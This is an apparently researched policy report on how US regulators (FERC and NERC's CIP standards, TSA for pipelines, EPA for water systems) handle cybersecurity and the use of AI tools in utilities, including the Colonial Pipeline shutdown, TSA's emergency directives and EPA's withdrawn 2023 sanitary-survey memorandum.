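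The staff's term for these products is "super intelligence" tools. That phrase usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but the examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes. FERC linked the tools to three requirements in CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access:

- Requirement 4 makes a utility authorise each person's access to important grid systems according to need, and check the permissions periodically.
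- Requirement 5 makes it remove access promptly when somebody leaves or changes jobs.
- Requirement 6 applies similar controls to sensitive information, such as network diagrams and security settings.

The lesson is useful evidence that FERC staff think existing access rules apply to AI tools. It is weaker evidence about how well the industry is doing, since the audits covered only several companies and FERC doesn't publish the individual results. Staff also did not create a new rule. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) carries a notice that such reports don't bind the Commission, and Ampyx Cyber writes that the 2026 report includes recommendations that go beyond what the standards require.

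### Which CIP requirements apply to an AI tool

A utility first has to work out whether the AI tool is itself a covered system. Under the 15-minute test in NERC's glossary, a computer is covered if its loss, failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it should have worked. An AI system that adjusts a large generator's output would easily meet this test. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably would not, even if a bad forecast left the utility short of power the next afternoon. The test predates generative AI and is based on how quickly harm could occur, so it leaves out many of the forecasting and planning tools that utilities use most.

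A tool outside the definition can still come under the rules because of where it runs or what information it can access. If it runs on a computer inside the protected network around a high- or medium-impact system, most of the same protections apply to that computer. If it connects from outside, CIP-005 requires the utility to control the connection. CIP-007 covers accounts, security patches and logs, and CIP-011 covers sensitive information. CIP-013 requires the utility to consider security when it buys equipment and software for these systems.

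Cloud services are a particular problem because most generative AI runs on the supplier's servers. Industrial Defender quotes a 2025 warning from FERC staff that utilities are unlikely to be able to show compliance for covered systems hosted in the cloud. The standards assume that the owner can identify and inspect the machines. The difficulty of showing compliance has probably kept commercial chatbots from directly controlling the high-voltage grid more effectively than any AI rule would have.

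CIP-004's access rules are written for people, which makes them hard to apply to AI agents. Before a utility gives an employee access to important systems, it must train them and check their background, including any criminal record. Neither step makes sense for software. An opinion post on Energy Central, an industry website, responds to calls to rewrite the standard so that an AI agent could qualify. Its author argues that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in one, so an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid.

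The conclusion about control seems right for now, but the argument would also rule out human operators, since nobody can definitively audit them either. Utilities accept that risk because operators have limited permissions, work with colleagues who can stop them, and lose their jobs if they behave recklessly. An AI agent could have the first two safeguards but not the third, so a named person would have to answer for what it did. CIP-004 currently has no category for that arrangement.

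The largest gap concerns changes to an AI tool after the utility approves it. CIP-010 requires owners of high- and medium-impact systems to record a baseline that includes the operating system, installed software versions, open network ports and security patches. When any of these changes, the utility must authorise the change and check whether it weakens security. But an AI tool can behave very differently while everything in the baseline stays the same. The table shows how the rules treat some common changes, including several that Ampyx Cyber thinks should trigger a new review.

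| Change | What applies on a high- or medium-impact system | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The utility installs AI software on a covered computer | CIP-010: authorise and document the change | The check looks at security controls, so nobody may test the quality of the advice |
| An agent gets access to a covered system | CIP-004 and CIP-007: authorise access and manage accounts | An agent that works through an engineer's account may leave no separate record |
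| A tool that could only read data gains power to issue commands | CIP-004: check permissions at least every 15 months | If nobody reports the change, the utility may not notice until that check |
| An employee connects the tool to a new data source | CIP-004 and CIP-011, if the data is sensitive grid information | Other data can alter the tool's advice without any review |
| The supplier replaces the model on its own servers | Usually nothing in the CIP-010 baseline changes | Operators may get different advice for the same readings, with no notice |

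A utility can close some of these gaps by contract, for example by requiring notice before the supplier changes a model. Ampyx Cyber also suggests logging prompts and an agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct an incident. These precautions are sensible, but CIP-013 binds the utility, not the supplier, so a supplier can refuse.

### The same assistant in two control rooms

Suppose a supplier sells an AI assistant that reads alarms and network diagrams after a fault and drafts the steps for restoring power. The assistant runs on the supplier's servers. A human operator reads the draft and operates the switches.

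A large transmission company that wants the assistant for a high-impact control center first has to apply the 15-minute test. It will argue that the assistant only gives advice and that operators can restore power without it. An auditor might answer that operators under pressure will follow the draft, so a corrupted one could cause harm within minutes. The company's argument is weaker because the reason to buy the assistant is that operators will rely on it. If the auditor wins, the company will struggle to show that a cloud service complies, and will probably need a version that runs on its own machines.

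Even if the company wins, it must still control the connection between the assistant and the protected network, keep records that an auditor can check, and decide who may see the diagrams, including whether the supplier's staff may. A serious failure could lead to a fine.

A city-owned utility buys the same assistant for its distribution control room. Its lines run at 12 kV and it receives power at 69 kV from a larger company, so the CIP standards don't apply. Federal rules don't require the city to authorise the supplier's access to its diagrams, and NERC won't audit that access. The city council and state law determine whether anyone checks it. A distribution utility comes partly under the CIP standards if it owns certain equipment, such as an automatic system that can cut off 300 megawatts or more of customers in an emergency, but most small utilities have nothing that large.

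One night the supplier updates the model, and the next day the assistant drafts a step that switches on the wrong line. At the transmission company, the error could overload neighbouring lines and spread, although other operators and automatic protection would probably limit it. In the city, any blackout would be small. But if a repair crew is working on that line, the error could kill someone. The federal rules protect the interconnected grid and barely address dangers like this one, so state safety rules and the utility's own procedures have to cover them.

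Neither utility would necessarily know that the model had changed, because CIP doesn't require the supplier to notify them. The transmission company's extra controls would make it easier to find out afterwards who had access and when, but they wouldn't have made the draft correct.

### Moving the line without a new law

The limits of federal authority are less fixed than the 100 kV test suggests. FERC's July 2026 order will add a new kind of regulated company, the owners and operators of large computing facilities, including the data centers that train and run AI.

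Data centers can disturb the grid because their equipment is sensitive to small changes in voltage. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid almost at once as facilities switched to backup power. In July 2026, FERC cited NERC's review of that event, among other evidence, when it wrote that large computing loads had "caused or contributed to" instability on several occasions.

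FERC told NERC to file initial standards and rules for registering the companies by December 31, 2026. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027. NERC had already proposed the year-end date. The order made that voluntary timeline mandatory, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). As of mid-October, the draft applied to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kV or above and still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026).

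Congress didn't have to act, because section 215 already covers "users" of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators. A data center that takes power directly from a high-voltage line is a user in the ordinary sense of the word. The order regulates how these facilities behave as electricity customers, not the AI that runs inside them or the AI that utilities use. FERC can move quickly when NERC agrees. In this case, NERC's committee authorised the project in March 2026, and the draft was nearly finished seven months later.

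A separate federal effort has met much more resistance. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman who spent 17 years as a state regulator in Virginia, called the proposal "bad law" and "bad policy" in E&E News' *‘The absolute edge of precedent’*. He argues that states have always regulated retail customers, and that a data center buying power from its local utility is a retail customer, however large. He also called the plan "a huge power grab" by FERC in a post quoted in Energy Central's *DOE data center fast track plan draws fire*.

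Christie also argues, in an opinion piece for Utility Dive, that states are already developing rules that protect both reliability and household bills. Virginia's commission, for example, has reviewed how the state's largest utility, Dominion, connects big customers and has ordered a new rate class for them. Dominion has requests for 70 gigawatts of new demand, compared with a record peak of 24.6 gigawatts. Developments Today's *The electricity system is colliding with the AI buildout* notes that loads on this scale also affect regional planning and wholesale markets, where FERC has authority.

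In May 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee about who should approve new transmission lines, Christie made the broader argument that FERC has neither the local expertise nor the "bandwidth" to judge hundreds of projects (Christie 2026, *Statement of Mark C. Christie*). That argument is persuasive for decisions that depend on local facts, such as who pays for a new substation, but much less so for a technical rule about how a data center must respond to a voltage dip, because the physics is the same in every state. Christie's criticisms concerned connection and siting, and he made them before FERC issued the July reliability order.

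FERC has so far avoided a single national rule on connections. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional organisations that run the grid and power markets under its jurisdiction to justify or revise their own rules for large loads (White & Case, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*). FERC commissioner Lindsay See called the work a "joint and overlapping task" for federal agencies, states and utilities in *Commissioner See's Remarks on Large Load Show Cause Orders* (2026). The law firm Balch (2026) thinks a federal rule would be most vulnerable in regions without such organisations, where one company usually bundles generation, transmission and retail service at state-approved rates.

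NARUC, the association of state utility commissioners, has urged FERC to state plainly that it claims no authority over distribution connections or retail sales. Federal rules for AI in distribution control rooms would face the same objection, and the text of section 215 would support the states. FERC could use the same power it used for data centers to set NERC a deadline for rules on AI in transmission control rooms.

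## What happened when pipeline security was left voluntary?

FERC can't regulate the security of local power lines because Congress never gave it the authority. Congress did give TSA authority over pipeline security in 2001, but for almost twenty years TSA asked companies to follow voluntary guidelines and wrote no binding cybersecurity rules. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led a company to shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline, and TSA issued its first mandatory requirements within three weeks.

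### How pipelines ended up with the airport security agency

The Transportation Department has regulated the safety of gas pipelines since 1968, and of oil and other hazardous-liquid pipelines since 1979. Its rules cover how companies design, build and operate their lines and how they plan for spills. In 1998 President Clinton also put the department in charge of pipeline security. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created TSA inside the department, mostly to protect air travel, but gave it security duties for every form of transport. A year later Congress moved TSA, including its responsibility for pipeline security, to the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), while the Transportation Department kept responsibility for pipeline safety. *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (Parfomak and Jaikaran, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces this history.

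In 2007 Congress told TSA to issue pipeline security regulations if it thought them appropriate, and TSA decided they weren't. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2008 that TSA's guidance was unenforceable without a regulation. TSA and the industry answered that companies were already running security programmes voluntarily. TSA also told Congress that cyber threats emerged much faster than the government could write rules. That is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but a weak one against requiring companies to report break-ins, because that requirement would hardly have gone out of date.

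FERC and the state commissions continued to set rates. FERC also approves new interstate gas lines, but it has no power over their security. State agencies inspect most local gas lines for safety in partnership with the Transportation Department.

Consider a gas company that owns an interstate pipeline, a city distribution network and a terminal at a port. It deals with at least seven government bodies:

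| Body | What it oversees at this company |
|---|---|
| TSA | Security of the pipelines it considers critical |
| Transportation Department and its state partners | Safety, including control-room procedures and emergency plans |
| FERC | Interstate rates and permission to build interstate lines |
| State utility commission | Rates and service on the city network |
| Coast Guard | Security of the port terminal, with cybersecurity rules since July 2025 |
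| CISA | Reports of cyber incidents, and technical help |
| Energy Department | Coordination and research, with no binding security rules |

Before 2021, a pipeline company could answer to most of these bodies without any of them requiring it to protect its control network against hackers, though some port and chemical sites had their own security rules. TSA and the Transportation Department had a written agreement dividing their responsibilities, but they left the pipeline annex unchanged from 2006 to 2020.

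Since then, the company's problem has become overlapping rules. *Cybersecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) compares three DHS rules under which a pipeline facility at a port could have to report the same cyber incident to the Coast Guard's channel "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's rule, and to CISA again within 72 hours under CISA's own rule. Only the Coast Guard's rule is final. The Service adds that nobody knows how many facilities would face all three, so the burden may be smaller than the industry's complaints suggest.

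### What GAO found in 2018

In December 2018, GAO published an audit of TSA's pipeline programme. The country had more than 3,000 pipeline companies, and TSA concentrated on the 100 systems that carried the most fuel, which its officials said moved about 85 percent of the energy. TSA staff visited company headquarters to compare security plans with the guidelines, and inspected sites that the companies had identified as critical. Companies could refuse either kind of review, though TSA officials said none had.

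TSA's pipeline security branch had 14 employees in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six in each year from 2015 to 2018. It reviewed no company headquarters in 2014. TSA officials blamed the drop in reviews between 2013 and 2015 on a reorganisation and on budget cuts that restricted travel. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed thought reviewers' limited cybersecurity expertise might hamper the reviews. According to Parfomak and Jaikaran, the programme had five employees in February 2019, none of them specialists in cybersecurity.

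Pipeline companies drew up their own lists of critical sites. Operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems told TSA they had none, which left TSA with no sites to inspect there. TSA's criteria were vague. One was whether losing a site could "cause mass casualties", with no number attached. Three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of this vagueness. TSA officials replied that companies knew their own systems best, and that those reporting no critical sites had enough spare capacity to cope if they lost any one site. That may have been true of some, but TSA was relying on the judgment of companies that could avoid inspections by reporting no critical sites.

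TSA's method for ranking the riskiest pipelines was also out of date. It had last run the ranking in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much fuel each system carried. The method treated the threat to every pipeline as equal and did not measure how vulnerable each one was to cyberattack. TSA based its March 2018 revision of the guidelines on the national cybersecurity framework but left out parts of it. A new version of the framework, with a section on suppliers, came out a month later, and TSA had no set schedule for updating its guidelines to match.

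The audit did contain some evidence for the voluntary approach. All ten operators said they had adopted the guidelines they considered applicable, and five called them at least somewhat effective. But GAO chose the ten from among the biggest systems, and the operators again decided for themselves which guidelines were applicable. One had not followed the recommended schedule for checking its vulnerabilities because it was short of staff.

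DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists every one as implemented, but TSA took five years to finish:

| Problem in 2018 | TSA's later fix |
|---|---|
| No schedule for updating the guidelines | Annual reviews, with an update at least every five years (March 2019) |
| No record of whether companies acted on TSA's advice | A tracking system (April 2020) |
| Vague criteria for critical sites | Clearer definitions, written with industry comments (December 2020) |
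| No plan for staffing or skills | A workforce study, which found that TSA needed 41 percent more staff (May 2021) |
| Old data and no outside review of the risk ranking | Newer data (December 2019), then new sources and an outside review (December 2023) |

These fixes improved TSA's management, but GAO's follow-up didn't measure whether they made pipelines harder to attack. TSA also didn't finish the workforce study until the month of the Colonial attack.

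### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese government hackers targeted 23 American pipeline operators, according to a later federal advisory. In February 2020, CISA described a ransomware attack that spread from a gas company's office network to the operational technology at a compressor station because the company had not properly separated the two. The company shut down its pipeline for two days.

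Colonial Pipeline runs about 5,500 miles of pipe from Texas to the New York area and carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office computers. Criminals using ransomware from a group called DarkSide had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The company shut the pipeline down that morning and restarted it on May 12. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half by value.

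The attackers hit Colonial Pipeline's office IT, and the company found no sign that they had reached the systems that run the pipeline. It shut the pipeline down as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the attack would spread. The weakness that hurt the public most was that Colonial couldn't safely keep fuel moving while the security of its office network was in doubt.

Before the attack, TSA had asked Colonial to take part in a voluntary review of its network security. When members of Congress pressed the company's chief executive about the review at a June 2021 hearing, he said that the pandemic and an office move had delayed it. TSA regulated pipeline security but had no cybersecurity rule that Colonial could have broken. The Transportation Department, which regulated pipeline safety, already had binding rules on control rooms. In May 2022 it proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million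 against Colonial, mostly because the company had not prepared adequately to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand. The department said that this failure had contributed to the national disruption.

One attack doesn't prove that binding rules would have worked better. The grid's CIP standards, for instance, concentrate on grid control systems and might not have protected a company's billing or email. But requiring a second login step on remote accounts would have made this break-in much harder, and requiring the company to be able to run the pipeline without its office network would have reduced the damage.

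### The emergency directives

A federal agency normally has to propose a rule, take comments and then issue a final version. TSA can skip those steps when it decides that it must act immediately to protect transport security. A directive issued this way lasts up to 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board is made up of senior officials from DHS, the Pentagon and other departments. The Energy Department has no seat on it, but DHS asked the department to review the first pipeline directive and it agreed, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021).

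TSA issued that directive on May 27, 2021, for operators of pipelines and liquefied gas facilities that it had identified as critical. They had to:

- name a cybersecurity coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour;
- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, which TSA later extended to 24;
- compare their security with TSA's guidelines, and report the gaps and a plan to fix them within 30 days.

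TSA said every company subject to the directive filed its assessment on time. The requirement was modest, but within a month TSA went from asking for information to receiving all of it.

In July 2021, TSA issued another directive, which required specific protections against ransomware for both IT and OT, a recovery plan, and a review of each company's network design. TSA treated the details as sensitive and didn't publish them at the time. Operators objected that the directive was too prescriptive and that TSA had used emergency powers to avoid a normal rulemaking, in which they could have pointed out problems.

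Their complaint had a practical basis. A prescriptive rule tells a company which steps to take, such as installing a security patch within a set number of days. An office can install a patch by restarting its laptops overnight, but a pipeline controller may run continuously for months, and restarting it at the wrong moment could interrupt the flow or leave operators unable to monitor the pipeline. TSA did let companies propose alternatives, but it had to approve each one, and it had only just begun hiring cybersecurity specialists.

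In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive as performance standards, which set required outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them. Companies had to control access, watch for intrusions, patch their systems according to risk, and separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running safely if hackers got into the office side. They had to write their methods into a plan for TSA to approve. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025), the current approach also requires an incident response plan and a yearly programme for testing whether the protections work.

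TSA's inspectors can then hold a company to its approved plan. This makes outcome rules less vague than they sound, although much depends on whether the person approving the plan can recognise a bad one. The strongest evidence for TSA's change of approach is that it kept the framework in its 2023 and 2024 renewals, while the original list lasted a year. The renewals are weaker evidence that the change improved security, because no one has published a measure of how much safer the pipelines are.

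### Proposals to take the job away from TSA

In 2018, two FERC commissioners, Neil Chatterjee and Richard Glick, argued that pipeline security belonged with an agency that understood the energy industry and had enough resources, and suggested the Energy Department. Others preferred the Transportation Department, which already had pipeline inspectors and long-standing relationships with the companies. Days after the Colonial shutdown, Glick, by then FERC's chairman, and commissioner Allison Clements called for mandatory pipeline standards like those for electricity.

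In late 2021 Representative Bobby Rush of Illinois introduced the Energy Product Reliability Act, which would have created a pipeline version of NERC under FERC's oversight. Supporters could point to the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, when failures of frozen gas equipment and power plants made each other worse. Gas plants generate a large share of American electricity, so it seemed odd for the grid to have binding standards when the pipelines supplying those plants had none. Pipeline companies replied that a new body would duplicate the work of TSA and the Transportation Department. The bill died without a vote in the full House.

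Other bills would have written TSA's existing role more firmly into law, given the Energy Department specific pipeline duties, or made FERC consult TSA before approving new gas pipelines. Members of Congress who defended the shared arrangement said it let each agency work on what it knew best.

Supporters of a transfer were right about expertise. TSA had to rewrite its July 2021 requirements, and an agency with more pipeline engineers might have avoided some of the mistakes. But the NERC model they preferred is slow. NERC and FERC took more than two years to produce the first version of the standard on monitoring grid networks, and its compliance dates run to October 2030. TSA imposed its pipeline requirements in weeks and corrected them within a year. A transfer would also have taken several years while the new regulator hired staff. The case for a NERC-like body is stronger on reliability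 in freezing weather, where no federal agency has clear authority over gas supply, than on cybersecurity, where TSA already has that authority.

### What binds pipeline operators now

TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 to replace the annual directives. It would cover 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline systems, and TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline operators would have to run a TSA-approved cybersecurity programme, evaluate it every year, and have independent assessors test it. They would also have to report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours. In January 2025 TSA's surface policy chief, Scott Gorton, told an industry audience that the agency was open to letting operators explain how they would protect their systems, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA aims for harmonization in proposed surface transportation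 cyber rule* (2025).

The comment period on TSA's proposed rule closed in February 2025. A month later, according to *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA* (Livesay, 2025), the committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, asked TSA what it planned to do with the proposal and whether the proposal balanced security against operational realities. By then President Trump had ordered agencies to cut regulation. The rule was still unfinished in June 2026, five years after the Colonial attack, when the Congressional Research Service warned that the order could delay it or narrow its scope. CISA's broader reporting rule, which would cover about 316,000 organisations in every critical sector, missed its legal deadline of October 2025. In late September 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described that rule as likely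 to move forward soon, with important details unsettled.

TSA therefore still relies on emergency directives in place of a permanent rule. The 2024 versions ran until May and July 2025, and the oversight board let TSA extend them unchanged if TSA's administrator found that the threat justified it. In late 2025 TSA published a notice providing for the July series to continue. The directives cover only operators that TSA considers critical, and its cybersecurity advice is still voluntary for most smaller companies. Its physical security advice is still voluntary for the whole industry, according to Parfomak's *Pipeline Physical Security*.

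Annual renewal makes companies plan multi-year investments around requirements that formally last a year, and it gives outsiders less chance to comment than a rulemaking would. A future administrator could also let the requirements lapse by not renewing them, whereas repealing a final rule would normally require a new round of public notice and comment.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators considering AI in utilities could repeat TSA's old reasons for waiting: the technology changes too fast, companies are already managing it, and the agency doesn't have the staff. The argument about speed is even more persuasive for AI than it was for ransomware, but the pipeline record suggests that simple duties can last. TSA has renewed its May 2021 directive every year with small changes, and it still requires companies to name a responsible person and report incidents. Whichever model a utility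 buys, similar rules for AI could require it to list the tools it uses, name the person responsible for each one, and report failures that affect equipment.

FERC could order NERC to write such duties into a standard for the high-voltage grid, but the pipeline case shows that an agency may leave a power like this unused for a long time unless something forces it to act. The 2018 audit had described most of the programme's problems in detail, yet TSA made nothing mandatory until after a shutdown.

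Outcome rules also suit AI better than lists do. The list of items that CIP-010 makes grid owners track misses a model that the supplier replaces on its own servers. A rule requiring a pipeline or substation to keep running safely when any outside AI service fails or gives bad advice would apply whichever model the supplier used. TSA's requirement to separate networks already works roughly this way. It would limit the damage from an AI agent that got out of the office network, even though TSA wrote it with human hackers in mind. DHS's 2025 notice did cite AI-developed malware as one reason to keep the directives.

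Network separation does not prevent bad forecasts. A pipeline company could meet every TSA outcome on access and monitoring and still have an AI tool that recommends the wrong pressure. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, the July 2024 version, includes disruptions caused by a loss of "system reliability" in its definition of operational disruption. A regulator might stretch that phrase to cover a faulty model update, but TSA wrote it for cyber incidents, and a clear AI rule would have to define what counts as a failure.

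Outcome rules also depend on the company being able to design its own protections and the regulator being able to judge them. TSA planned to have 34 pipeline security positions by the end of 2021 and would have needed only 46 headquarters reviews to cover the top 100 systems, because some companies own several. Thousands of small utilities couldn't write their own security plans, and nobody could review them all. A town whose pump controller has no password is better served by a short list of required steps, starting with setting a password. Even at Colonial, the attackers got in through a weakness that a good list would have covered.

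The pipeline case is also a poor guide to how quickly government can act. TSA could issue its directive within three weeks because Congress had given it the authority twenty years earlier and a fuel shortage made the emergency obvious. A forecasting model that slowly gets worse may never cause such an obvious emergency. Interstate pipelines were also already under federal jurisdiction, so TSA didn't have to fight states over who was in charge. EPA had no comparably clear authority over water systems' cybersecurity when attackers hit them in July 2026.

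## Why do water systems have no binding cybersecurity standards?

Congress requires larger water systems to study their cybersecurity risks but not to fix the problems they find. In 2023 EPA tried to go further by having state inspectors check the computers that control drinking-water systems of every size. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the plan in court, and EPA withdrew it within the year. Members of Congress have since proposed having EPA write standards, having an industry body write them, and offering grants with no standards attached.

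### What section 1433 requires

After the September 11 attacks, lawmakers worried that someone might poison a reservoir or blow up a pumping station. In 2002 they amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its weak points and send EPA the assessment. (A community system supplies the same homes all year, unlike a campsite with its own well.) In 2018 Congress rewrote this part of the Act, section 1433, and kept the 3,300 threshold.

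The current version appears in the U.S. Code's *Community water system risk and resilience*. A covered system has four things to do:

- It assesses the risks from natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including the risks to its computers and other automated systems.
- Within six months, it writes an emergency response plan, which must include strategies for improving cybersecurity.
- It certifies to EPA that it has completed each document.
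- It reviews both documents every five years and certifies again.

EPA's *Section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act FAQs* (2020) explains the certification, which is little more than the system's name, a date and a statement that the work is complete. EPA no longer receives the assessment itself, because a file of every large system's weak points would be a tempting target. But EPA lost an easy way to check the assessments' quality.

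A utility could therefore accurately write that its pump controller is on the open internet with no password, list a replacement among its strategies, certify that the required paperwork was complete, and leave the controller alone until the next review. An AI tool that runs pumps would presumably belong in the assessment as an automated system, but the supplier could replace the model many times in the five years between reviews.

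Most systems don't have to do even this much. The Congressional Research Service counts nearly 49,500 community systems serving more than 324 million people. About 81 percent of these systems are small, serving 3,300 people or fewer, and together they have 7 percent of the customers. The first two rows of the table apply those percentages to the totals. The wastewater figure comes from Hinchman.

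| Kind of system | Roughly how many | Who uses it | Duty under section 1433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | 9,400 | 301 million residents | Assess, plan and certify |
| Community systems serving 3,300 or fewer | 40,100 | 23 million residents | None, though they can assess voluntarily |
| Other public water systems, such as a rural school's well | 94,500 | Pupils, workers and visitors | None |
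| Wastewater systems | 16,500 | Homes and businesses on sewers | None |

Congress had a case for exempting smaller systems. The 19 percent of community systems that must do assessments serve 93 percent of community-system customers, and larger systems can spread the cost of a security specialist over more bills. But the July 2026 attackers also shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people that owed EPA no assessment.

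The law covered Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people. EPA's schedule required cities that size to certify their latest response plans by June 30, 2026, four weeks before hackers got into Plymouth's controllers. Fourteen of the sixteen sites they reached were sewer lift stations, which section 1433 doesn't cover. The smallest covered systems have until December 31, 2026 to certify their plans.

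### How well the larger systems comply

Many larger systems have not completed the documents that section 1433 requires, even though they write and evaluate these themselves. In a 2024 enforcement notice, EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the section's basic requirements. The national rate could be lower, because EPA may have inspected systems it already had doubts about. Inspectors also found utilities that had never changed default passwords or that still let former employees log in.

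In 2024, EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, scanned 1,062 drinking-water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people, for cybersecurity weaknesses visible over the internet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of the systems, which serve about 26.6 million people.

That is 9 percent, much lower than 70, but the two figures measure different things. A utility can have an incomplete plan and a well-protected plant, or the reverse. An outside scan can't detect a password that the whole staff shares, or a control network that anyone in the billing office can reach. On the other hand, some of the weaknesses it flags may lead only to an old web page. The 9 percent is probably an underestimate for these systems, which are among the largest in the country and should be among the best protected.

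EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions over section 1433 among about 9,400 systems between 2020 and 2024. More enforcement would produce more complete documents but not necessarily safer controllers, because the section sets no security standard for EPA to enforce.

### The 2023 memorandum

EPA then looked for a way to act without a new law. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, state inspectors visit water systems, typically every three years, for what regulations call a sanitary survey. They examine the source, pumps and treatment equipment, and check how staff run them. When they find a serious deficiency, the state can make the utility correct it.

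On March 3, 2023, EPA told the states in a memorandum that existing regulations already required inspectors to evaluate the cybersecurity of a system's operational technology (OT) during these surveys. EPA reasoned that a survey must review a system's equipment and operation, and that a networked controller is equipment that operates the plant. States could add the check to the survey or use an equivalent process. Utilities would have had to repair the weaknesses that inspectors found, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles.

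The plan would have reached small towns as well as cities because inspectors visit both, but most of those inspectors know water treatment and pumps rather than computer networks. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, which represents large public utilities, warned that the plan wouldn't improve cybersecurity and could put sensitive information at risk.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged EPA's cybersecurity memorandum in their regional federal appeals court on April 17, according to Mitchell Williams' *US Environmental Protection Agency Interpretive Memorandum Addressing Cybersecurity*. AWWA, the water professionals' association, and the National Rural Water Association, which represents small systems, joined them and then asked the court to suspend the memorandum during the case. *EPA's Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order* (2023), from ASDWA, the association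 of state drinking-water administrators, reported that the court agreed on July 12. Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023) reports that the states and associations asked the judges two weeks later to review the memorandum itself.

The judges never ruled on that request. On October 11, Radhika Fox, then head of EPA's water office, withdrew the memorandum "due to litigation". *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) also encouraged states to keep checking cybersecurity voluntarily. Law360's case history, *State of Missouri, et al v. EPA, et al* (2023), lists the suspension, the July filings and the withdrawal, but no decision on whether the memorandum was legal.

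The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2023) granted the suspension in a single sentence without giving reasons. Courts usually grant such a stay only if the challengers have a fair chance of winning, but nobody outside the court knows which of their arguments the judges found persuasive.

That matters because the challengers had two objections with very different consequences.

The challengers' procedural objection was that EPA had skipped the usual proposal and comment period. An agency can do that if it is only explaining an existing duty, which is what EPA said it was doing. The challengers said the memorandum created a new duty. If they had won on this point alone, EPA could have proposed the same requirement, taken comments, and issued it as a formal rule a year or two later.

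The statutory objection was that the Safe Drinking Water Act doesn't let EPA include cybersecurity in sanitary surveys at all. If the court had accepted that, taking public comments wouldn't have helped, and only Congress could have given EPA the power.

The statutory objection seems the more serious one. Congress had already dealt with cybersecurity in section 1433, where it left out small systems and had the rest certify their own work. It would be odd if the same Act already required inspectors to check every system's computers. Still, EPA had a reasonable answer. A sanitary survey is meant to find out whether a plant can deliver safe water, and a plant where a stranger can change the chlorine dose arguably can't. The question was close in 2023, but EPA's position became harder to defend in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear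 statutes.

*State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy*, by the law firm Wiley, suggested that the case might show how far agencies across the government could use "creative interpretations" of old laws to impose new cybersecurity duties. Because EPA withdrew, the case produced no ruling on that question. An agency that wants to stretch an old safety statute to cover AI will face the same two objections.

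### What EPA can do now

GAO recommended in August 2024 that EPA evaluate its legal powers and ask for more if it needed them. EPA finished the evaluation in January 2025. Its report sets out minimum security measures for the sector and reviews the laws and voluntary programmes EPA could use to get utilities to adopt them. EPA found that no law requires wastewater systems or small drinking-water systems to assess their cybersecurity risks, and that its powers under the drinking-water and clean-water laws were too limited to fill that gap. The report suggested several changes to the law, but GAO still lists its recommendation as only partially addressed because EPA has yet to deal with the limits it found.

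EPA still has some powers, which Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky describe in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). It can make the larger systems complete their assessments and plans, and in an emergency it can order a utility to deal with a critical flaw. The emergency power might be useful soon after a credible warning about one city, but it is a poor tool for getting thousands of towns to set passwords.

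Otherwise, EPA relies on offering water systems help. EPA (2026) reported in February that during 2025 it had identified weaknesses at 277 water systems and eliminated 350 vulnerabilities, and its water chief said the agency was doing "everything within its authority". This help can remove a danger in days, while a rule would take years. But those 277 systems are well under 1 percent of community water systems, and attackers still found dozens of poorly protected controllers that July.

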